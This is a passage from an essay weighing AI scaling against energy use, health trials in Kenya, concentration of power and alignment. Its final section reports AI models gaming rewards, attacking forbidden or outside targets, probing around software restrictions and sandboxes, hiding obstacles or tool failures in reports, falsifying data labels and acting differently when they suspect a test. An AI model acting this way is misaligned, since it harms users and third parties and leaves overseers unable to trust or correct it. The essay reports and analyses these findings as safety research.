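The team then tried the eight general models, which had between 222 million and 11 billion parameters, on three of the tasks. All the tests ran in one region, so emissions rise and fall with energy:

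| | Task-specific models, g CO₂e per 1,000 queries | General models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.32 | 2.66 and 4.67 | 8 and 15 |
| Finding an answer in a text | 0.70 | 2.34 and 2.36 | 3 |
| Summarising | 4–10 | 20–30 | 2–8 |

The first two rows compare individual models. On one set of science questions the gap was larger, with 0.3 g for the most efficient task-specific models and 10 g for general ones. The phrase "orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary fits that case better than most of the others. The gap exists mainly because a classifier only chooses between a few labels, while a general model picks each word from its whole vocabulary. In summarising, where both kinds of model write text, most of the difference seemed to come from model size.

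Luccioni and colleagues concluded that they saw no convincing case for general models where the task is well defined, as in web search or navigation. On energy alone this is persuasive. But the models processed one query at a time, unlike a busy commercial service, and the general models were on average more accurate at classification, so the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. (Whether specialised models can match that accuracy depends on the field.)

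Newer measurements partly agree. A white paper by the emissions-accounting company Watershed, cited by Skeptical Science, also puts text classification at thousandths of a watt-hour and agents at 50 to 500 Wh. Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models and found that some used up to 27 times as much energy as another that scored at least as high. In the most extreme case, a 30-billion-parameter Granite model used 1,307 Wh to score 77.6 with reasoning on, while a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model used 49 Wh to score 79.5 without it.

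However, they included no task-specific models, so they didn't repeat the 2023 comparison. They also found that a model's number of parameters predicts its energy use poorly, and that the number of tokens it writes is a better predictor. Mistral says that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size for the same number of tokens, but a small model that reasons at length can easily use more energy than a large one that answers immediately.

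### Does efficiency reduce the total?

Energy per AI task has fallen fast. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year before, mostly because of better models, and the IEA reports that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. With a tenfold fall in energy per task, that increase would imply 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, but the IEA found that major providers had only three times as many active users as a year earlier. Much of the remaining growth in electricity use presumably came from training and heavier tasks such as video and agents.

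When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

AI looks like a case of the Jevons paradox, but the figures don't prove it. Electricity use might also have risen because the models became more useful or because investors paid for data centres ahead of demand. The paradox applies only if AI would use less electricity today had its efficiency not improved. That may well be true, since Google's median prompt would take 8 Wh at the efficiency of May 2024, and companies would have offered far less AI for free. Ostrovsky thinks that larger models, and the customers they attract, have outweighed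 the savings. The same could happen with the alternatives to scaling. A small model saves energy on each task it takes over from a large one, but it may also be cheap enough that people add it to every search box and email program.

The main counter-argument is that AI could save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption and nearly four times what all data centres are expected to use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to adoption, and energy companies told the IEA that they lack the necessary digital skills. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole saving.

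Most of the saving also would not depend on larger foundation models. Ostrovsky points out that many of these uses rely on traditional machine learning that manages heating, cooling or a power grid. Large language models might contribute by speeding up scientific discovery, but nobody can yet reliably estimate by how much.

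## Do larger models serve social goals better?

Larger models can help with a wider range of problems, including those of people nobody would build a special tool for. For narrow jobs such as predicting a patient's risk, much smaller models have often done just as well. In a large randomised trial in Kenya, a general language model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not measurably improve their patients' health.

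The social goals considered here are better health and education, a stable climate, AI that works for people of every language and community, and a fair distribution of power over the technology. Benchmarks measure none of these. A model that scores higher on medical exams serves health only if patients end up healthier, and a tutoring program serves education only if students can later do the work without it.

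### Small models in health and education

Varoquaux and colleagues think the pursuit of scale works against social goals. They argue that performance on many tasks stops improving beyond a certain model size, and that many useful applications don't need a large model. The cost of the largest models also narrows research and gives a few companies control over the technology.

The evidence for the first claim is a set of plots of performance against memory use or running time on six kinds of task. A 1-gigabyte model did well at outlining structures in medical images, and 0.7 gigabytes were enough to detect objects in photographs. Understanding text could take more than 20 gigabytes, but performance varied as much among models of similar size as between small and large ones.

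If performance levels off near the top score, a small model is already good enough, and if it levels off well below that, the task probably needs something other than size, such as better data. Neither is a reason to buy a larger model. However, the text results date from 2023, before reasoning models, and general models have since improved a great deal at text.

For the second claim, Varoquaux and colleagues cite these comparisons from health and education:

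| Task | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting seizure outcomes in epilepsy | 2023 | Logistic regression, boosted trees and deep learning did equally well |
| Making predictions from health records | 2018 | Logistic regression matched deep learning, according to the study's own appendices |
| A benchmark of health records | 2021 | Deep learning underperformed |
| Tracking what a student has learned | 2019 | A random embedding beat trained deep and Bayesian models |

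Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A random embedding turns a student's record into numbers without any training, so its win is surprising.

Simple methods do well in medicine partly because medical datasets are often small. A large model trained on a few hundred patients can memorise quirks in their data and then predict poorly for new patients. Medical data also often come in tables, which suit tree-based methods. These are faster than neural networks and usually predict better on such data. According to Varoquaux and colleagues, the difficulty in many applications lies in deciding what to do with a prediction and knowing how far to trust it. If a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% risk, about thirty of them should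 turn out to have the problem, but adding parameters does not guarantee this.

All four comparisons predate current models, and three predate ChatGPT. They tested simple methods against neural networks trained for the task, so they provide little evidence about foundation models pre-trained on a huge amount of other data. Pre-training might help most where patient data are scarce, but anyone who wants a hospital to pay for the larger model should have to demonstrate this. Varoquaux and colleagues ask researchers to compare every large system with simpler baselines, which is sensible because running a logistic regression costs almost nothing.

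### People without a tool of their own

The best reply to this argument is that many specialized tools never get built, because each needs its own data, experts and maintenance. A rich hospital may find that worthwhile for epilepsy, but a small clinic that sees skin rashes, fevers, toothache and high blood pressure in the same morning won't get a separate model for each. A general model spreads its development costs over everyone who uses it.

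The trial in Kenya gives an idea of the savings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), put the cost of using the language model at $0.04 per patient. Suppose that a special tool costs $F$ to build and nothing to run. It becomes cheaper than the general model only after

$$n = \frac{F}{0.04}$$

patients. If $F$ is $100,000, which is only an illustration, that means 2.5 million patients. A tool for a common disease could reach this number across a whole country, but a tool for a rare disease or a small language could not. The calculation leaves out the work of connecting the model to the clinic's records, but a special tool would need that too.

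The people concerned often have few alternatives. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Clinics there have tried older, rule-based software, but it was rigid and required a lot of data entry. A language model can work from the notes clinicians already write.

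This is an argument for general models, and it supports the largest ones only to the extent that a model must be large to be broad and reliable. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, which by Erdil's estimates had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-4.

### The trials at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It built a tool called AI Consult, which checks what clinicians enter in patient records and alerts them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

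These results are encouraging but come from interested parties. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* names OpenAI as the funder and notes that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. All 18 authors worked for Penda, OpenAI or Nairobi County. Fewer errors also may not make patients healthier, since many people who visit a clinic would recover anyway.

The 2026 trial therefore followed the patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Three of the 15 authors worked for Penda and none for OpenAI. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported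 the work.

An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that the outcome was less likely with the tool:

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The notes and plans clearly improved. Treatment failures may have fallen by about five per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. Before adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, at 2.2% compared with 2.0%. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread so unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic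 90 saw a clinician with it and 585 saw one without.

The trial found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The tool did not appear to cause serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

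Agweyu and colleagues suggest several reasons why patients' health might have improved less than the notes did. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a poorer clinic. Two weeks may also be too short to see every effect. Much of what determines a patient's recovery happens outside the clinic.

### Would a larger model have helped more?

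Both studies compared clinicians who had a general model with clinicians who had none, so they can't show whether a larger model would have been better for patients than a smaller one. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning clinicians to a large model, a small model or none, keeping everything else about the tool the same, and comparing patients' outcomes.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A larger model that made half as many unsafe suggestions would improve about 2% of these alerts. Persuading clinicians to act on good advice could improve care in many more cases. But the review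 covered only the alerts the tool raised, and a larger model might also catch errors that GPT-4o missed. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

The experiment would have to be big. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

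patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates in the two groups. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, about what the Penda trial estimated, takes around 10,800 patients per group. The trial had fewer than half that. If a larger model then lowered the rate from 1.5% to 1.3%, detecting the difference would take about 54,000 per group. Both numbers should be higher still, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

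Comparing the quality of notes would be much cheaper, since a sample of 2,000 visits was enough to show a clear improvement. A small model that did as well as a large one on that measure would be a strong candidate for clinics with little money. However, better notes don't necessarily mean better outcomes, since notes improved in the Penda trial without a measurable gain for patients.

The same design would work in schools, with an exam taken without AI as the outcome. Figures on use can't replace such a study because they don't measure learning. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), four in five university students now use generative AI, but that includes any who have a chatbot write their essays and learn nothing.

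### Languages and communities

More training data should, in theory, help a model serve more kinds of people. Suppose that a language makes up 0.01% of the available text. A dataset of 300 billion tokens, the size used for Gopher, would contain 30 million tokens of that language. The 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would contain 3.3 billion, giving the model about a hundred times as much to learn from. This advantage of scale lasts until developers have used all the text that exists in the language, so people whose language is rarely written down gain little from it.

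Varoquaux and colleagues reply that large datasets still reflect only some communities, regions and populations. This gap can matter even when a model handles the local language well. Agweyu and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on material from rich countries' health systems may not fit the diseases and resources of poorer countries. Penda instructed GPT-4o to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines, but an instruction can correct only problems someone has thought of.

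Large datasets also make such problems hard to find. They have become too large for developers to document, either while assembling them or afterwards, so nobody really knows what is in them. Varoquaux and colleagues call this "documentation debt", citing a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. As a result, a clinic in Nairobi can't check whether a model has learned from patients like its own.

One study of LAION's collections of images and captions found that problematic content grew faster than the collections did. In 2023, a researcher reported that the collections included child sexual abuse material, and several hosting platforms removed them. By then, developers had trained dozens of image generators on versions of the data.

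A smaller dataset may be just as unfair as a large one, but it is easier to inspect, so someone is more likely to notice the unfairness. Varoquaux and colleagues themselves mention a 2021 study of AI that underdiagnosed patients from historically under-served groups. A small model trained on a hospital's own records will reproduce whatever its doctors have overlooked.

### Who controls the technology

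Varoquaux and colleagues' third claim is that the largest models give power to the few companies that can pay for them, because most others have to rent computing resources from those companies. In 2023, three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised. Start-ups were paying cloud providers up to 80% or 90% of what they raised in early funding rounds, so some of the investment returned to the investors.

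Reviewers ask for experiments at a scale that most university laboratories can't afford, so researchers turn to companies for help. This may discourage them from questioning the value of scale, and it draws attention away from problems that small models could help solve. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of new American computer science PhDs specialising in AI rose from 10% to 19%, while a shrinking share of graduates stayed in academia.

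Stanford HAI reports that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. This figure understates universities' role in AI research, because frontier models are by definition among the most expensive things AI researchers build. But it does show that companies decide what most of these models are for. For example, OpenAI softened its ban on military uses in 2024 and later partnered with the weapons company Anduril. Varoquaux and colleagues object that the public had no say in this.

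Scale isn't the only cause of concentration, though. They compare it to personal computing in the 1990s, when a few firms came to control the market without enormous training runs, and innovation slowed. They also cite a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm to deny patients care, but they give no evidence that the algorithm was large. Even if all models were small, one supplier could still dominate the market and insurers could still look for reasons to deny claims.

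An expert panel reached similar conclusions about power in the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. According to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the report's main findings include that frontier development is concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors, which raises international concerns about who will have access to the best systems. AI is also changing the lives of billions of people who have had little say in it. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a survey in the report in which 56% of experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

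The panel for Stanford's 100-year AI study credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is running into limits on data and compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more in the next phase. Her headline goes further than the panel's finding. Epoch AI's estimates leave room for much larger training runs until about 2030, so the limits seem more likely to make scaling expensive than to stop it.

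Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer, which could make AI less affordable for poor users. If the price rose 3.7-fold, as energy use did in Yang and Armour's tests, the $0.04 consultation in Nairobi would cost about $0.15, cancelling the saving on antibiotics.

The financial benefits have so far gone largely to investors. According to Constantin, the AI100 report attributes more than 15% of American stock market gains in 2025 to Nvidia but finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in other work. A Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours.

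Open-weight models could spread some of the power. A clinic network that ran one on its own or rented servers would not depend on a single company to keep the service available and affordable. But someone would still have to pay for the servers, which for DeepSeek's V4-Pro must store 1.6 trillion parameters. The clinics would also have had no say in what DeepSeek trained the model on.

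## Does alignment improve with scale?

Larger models are usually better at inferring what people want, but this doesn't ensure that they do it. Pre-training with more data and compute mainly extends a model's capabilities, while its behaviour depends heavily on later training. OpenAI and Anthropic reported much better behaviour from several of their new models in 2026, and the improvement seems mostly due to changes in training.

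A chatbot might tell a patient that two drugs are safe together because its training data never mentioned the interaction. Scale should help with this kind of error. But a chatbot that has learned about the interaction might still say the drugs are safe, because human raters rewarded reassuring answers. A larger model could make this second error just as often, and more convincingly. Many tests count both errors the same way, so a rising score can mean better knowledge, better behaviour or both.

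*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless case of reward hacking at OpenAI. A reward model, which scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models being trained learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models ended up fixated on mischievous creatures. More compute wouldn't have prevented this, because a more capable model learns what earns a reward at least as well as a less capable one.

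### Early findings

The first widely cited evidence suggested that scale made models less truthful. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that misconceptions lead some people to answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that learns to predict web text also learns the misconceptions in it, and larger models learn them better. Small models also benefited from the scoring rule, since a vague or irrelevant answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false.

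OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pre-training alone, but much better after training on human feedback. The same kind of training had already led raters to prefer a small model's answers to GPT-3's.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, one of which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $900 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and wins. It was still a bad bet, but larger models more often judged such bets by their outcome.

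*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2023) then tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the models in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first and then recovered. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on the betting task. However, many of the tasks tested whether a familiar pattern could distract a model from the question, so the recovery is mainly evidence about ability rather than alignment.

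Ganguli and colleagues studied something closer to alignment in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They asked Anthropic's models to avoid stereotypes and discrimination. The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally improved with model size and with more training on human feedback. Scale helps here because a small model may not grasp what a stereotype is, but it helps only when someone gives the instruction.

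*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions of varying difficulty in areas such as addition, anagrams and geography. Larger models with more training on instructions got more answers right, but they also often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given no real answer. They still made some errors on easy questions, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes.

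That study included models up to GPT-4, and there is some evidence of progress since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the flagship model released in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because the conversations come from users of earlier models, possibly including Sol.

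### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how far safety benchmarks differ from ordinary tests of ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. To do this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

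They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means perfect agreement and 0% means none. They did the same with training compute, where they could estimate it. Two popular alignment benchmarks gave these results:

| | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a language model grades conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
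| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench correlates with general capability at least as strongly as the ability tests do with one another. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

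Tests of other kinds of safety gave different results. Scores on TruthfulQA and a test of ethical knowledge rose with capability. Scores on tests of tendencies, such as seeking power in text adventure games or telling users what they want to hear, did not improve in the same way. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons because they knew more.

The first group still has value, because a model that misunderstands half of its instructions is useless, and scale helps models understand instructions. The models sampled also ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size, so the correlation could be much weaker among frontier models, which all understand instructions well.

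The MASK benchmark, published in 2025 by a team that Ren also led, tries to separate honesty from accuracy. Researchers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it takes to be true. They then ask again in a situation that pressures the model to lie, such as writing as the publicist of a company in trouble. A second answer that contradicts the first counts as a lie, even if the first was wrong. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Arguably, a model playing a publicist is following instructions and deceives nobody who knows about the role. But MASK still measures something TruthfulQA misses, because a model could know every fact tested in MASK and still fail it completely.

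### Consistent errors and random ones

A model may fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by doing something different each time. The first kind of failure is more worrying if the wrong thing amounts to a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the mixture changes as models and tasks grow. They split the error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

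Bias is what is still wrong after averaging a model's answers to the same question. Variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. The measure they care about is the share of error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0. If all its errors are inconsistent, the figure is 1.

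The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, programming problems and questions about AI risk.

On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the team also compared a model's attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

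Increasing model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of very capable AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

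That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A rising share of random errors doesn't require more random errors, as these made-up figures show:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The larger model has both lower bias and lower variance. Its incoherence more than doubles only because bias falls faster than variance. The paper acknowledges that a model can have a lower error rate and higher incoherence, but the word "incoherent" makes this easy to forget.

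Most of the tasks also have little to do with goals. A consistently wrong answer in chemistry is not evidence that a model has a goal. The open-ended questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to disconnection, are more relevant, but they have no correct answer from which to calculate bias, so the team could measure only how much the answers differed. But an agent can vary its actions while its goal stays the same, as when a burglar tries the door one night and the window the next.

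An OpenAI test found a failure that doesn't look random. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards chose some of the hardest problems from the same kind of test and planted a second, forbidden target near each one. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that takes a shortcut in more than half of its runs seems to have learned to put the score first. Hägele and colleagues leave room for this, since they call for more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward.

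### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI also tested how often its models cause unwanted outcomes in realistic office work, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data. The tasks were deliberately confusing, but each had a safe solution. The company doesn't disclose model sizes, so this table uses scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, as a rough guide to capability:

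| | Medical score | Misaligned outcomes | Misaligned outcomes with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Among the three GPT-5.6 models, behaviour didn't improve with capability. Sol had the highest medical score but did almost as badly as Luna, which had the lowest. Astra then did far better than all three. It is more capable, but OpenAI had also changed its training, from the mix of pre-training data to the way it graded answers in reinforcement learning, and had specifically trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. A written policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate by more than half, without any change to the model.

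Astra did better than Sol on several other tests. One tests whether a model respects a software restriction that blocks an action. Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on it. In another test, a search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

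However, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days with the model and considers the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence for or against alignment. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

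OpenAI's best response to this problem was to test the models on real work. It took 54,218 earlier tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the last step in a simulated workspace, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and Astra received 34. In one case, Astra had given a recurring agent much broader permissions than its job needed. Because there were so few flags, a rough calculation suggests that the true reduction from Sol to Astra could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

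The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more serious weakness. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra responded to instructions much better than a model in MIRI's survey, which cheated in 80% of runs under the original prompt and in 95% after being asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. But users can't anticipate every boundary a model might cross.

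The improvement did not continue in later versions. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

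Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He may be right, though scores would also stay level if behaviour had not changed. Either way, the more capable model showed no general improvement in alignment.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's most direct figures come from more than 1,800 tasks that it set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks had no solution within the rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model took an unauthorised action:

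| | Share of tasks with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at finding software flaws, rediscovering 89.6% of a set of known ones compared with 81.3%. Yet the two took unauthorised actions about equally often, while Mythos 5 did so more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. The rate seems to depend much more on when and how Anthropic trained a model than on how capable the model is. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

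With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though that model took unauthorised actions about half as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. It seems reasonable for the rating to depend on more than these figures, because a falling rate on one test doesn't rule out problems the developer hasn't tested for.

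Neither company has published an experiment that isolates the effect of scale by training models of several sizes on the same data, with the same later training, and comparing their behaviour. The Qwen3 comparison by Hägele and colleagues resembles this, but it stops at 32 billion parameters and mostly measures errors on exams. The 2026 records compare successive products, and developers change many things from one to the next.

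### Capable models as research assistants

Defenders of scaling can argue that capable models make alignment research easier, even if capability doesn't produce alignment by itself. OpenAI's own tests depended on language models to simulate the workspaces and flag misbehaviour, because no team of people could readily re-run 54,218 tasks and read every result. To check the simulation, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the real record of a task from Astra's simulated one. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

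Automated attackers have also helped OpenAI make its models more robust to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that try to redirect an agent. OpenAI trained Astra against a program that invents such attacks, and in OpenAI's own tests the share that succeeded fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. An outside company, Gray Swan, attacked each scenario up to 15 times and found a proportionally smaller improvement, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The difference may partly reflect the repeated attempts, but an outside test is also less likely to resemble Astra's training.

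A model that helps with safety research has to be trustworthy. In a simulated research task set by Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. In its own simulations of AI safety research, AISI found no sabotage by Astra and very few refusals to help. If those results hold outside simulations, the newest models are much safer assistants than the ones they replaced. Even at a rate of 0.17%, though, a laboratory that delegated a million labelling jobs would have about 1,700 falsified ones to find.

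METR found that models remain weak at work that requires judgment, and deciding whether a model is aligned requires a lot of it. Models can already help run tests at scale, but it is less clear that they can decide which tests are worth running.

### Rarer misbehaviour with larger consequences

Even a steady fall in the rate of misbehaviour may not make AI safer, because a more capable model can do more damage each time. Fogelson and colleagues express this with a simple formula for expected harm:

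$$H(t, \epsilon) = \epsilon\, r^t$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of tasks in which the model misbehaves, $t$ is the time in years and $r$ is the factor by which the harm from one instance grows each year. If the rate halves every year and the harm per instance triples, expected harm is multiplied by $\frac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$, so it rises by half each year. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 4% of tasks and that each instance costs $1,000:

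| Year | Rate of misbehaviour | Harm per instance | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $1,000 | $40 |
| 1 | 2% | $3,000 | $60 |
| 2 | 1% | $9,000 | $90 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $27,000 | $135 |
| 4 | 0.25% | $81,000 | $202.50 |

A benchmark would record a sixteenfold improvement over these four years, while the expected harm from each task grows fivefold. If people also double the number of tasks they give the model each year, total expected harm triples annually.

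Nobody has measured $r$, and the tripling is only an illustration. The value of $r$ depends partly on the access people give a model. An agent that works on a test copy of a database can't destroy the real one, however capable it is. Developers and users could therefore keep $r$ down by limiting permissions, though this would make the model less useful.

The formula shows how fast behaviour has to improve. In OpenAI's re-run of staff tasks, serious flags fell by a factor of 2.1 between Sol and Astra, so expected harm fell unless each instance became more than 2.1 times as harmful. Anthropic's rate of unauthorised actions fell by a factor of almost seven between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which came out ten weeks apart. If these results carry over to real use, both improvements easily outpace a yearly tripling of harm per instance.

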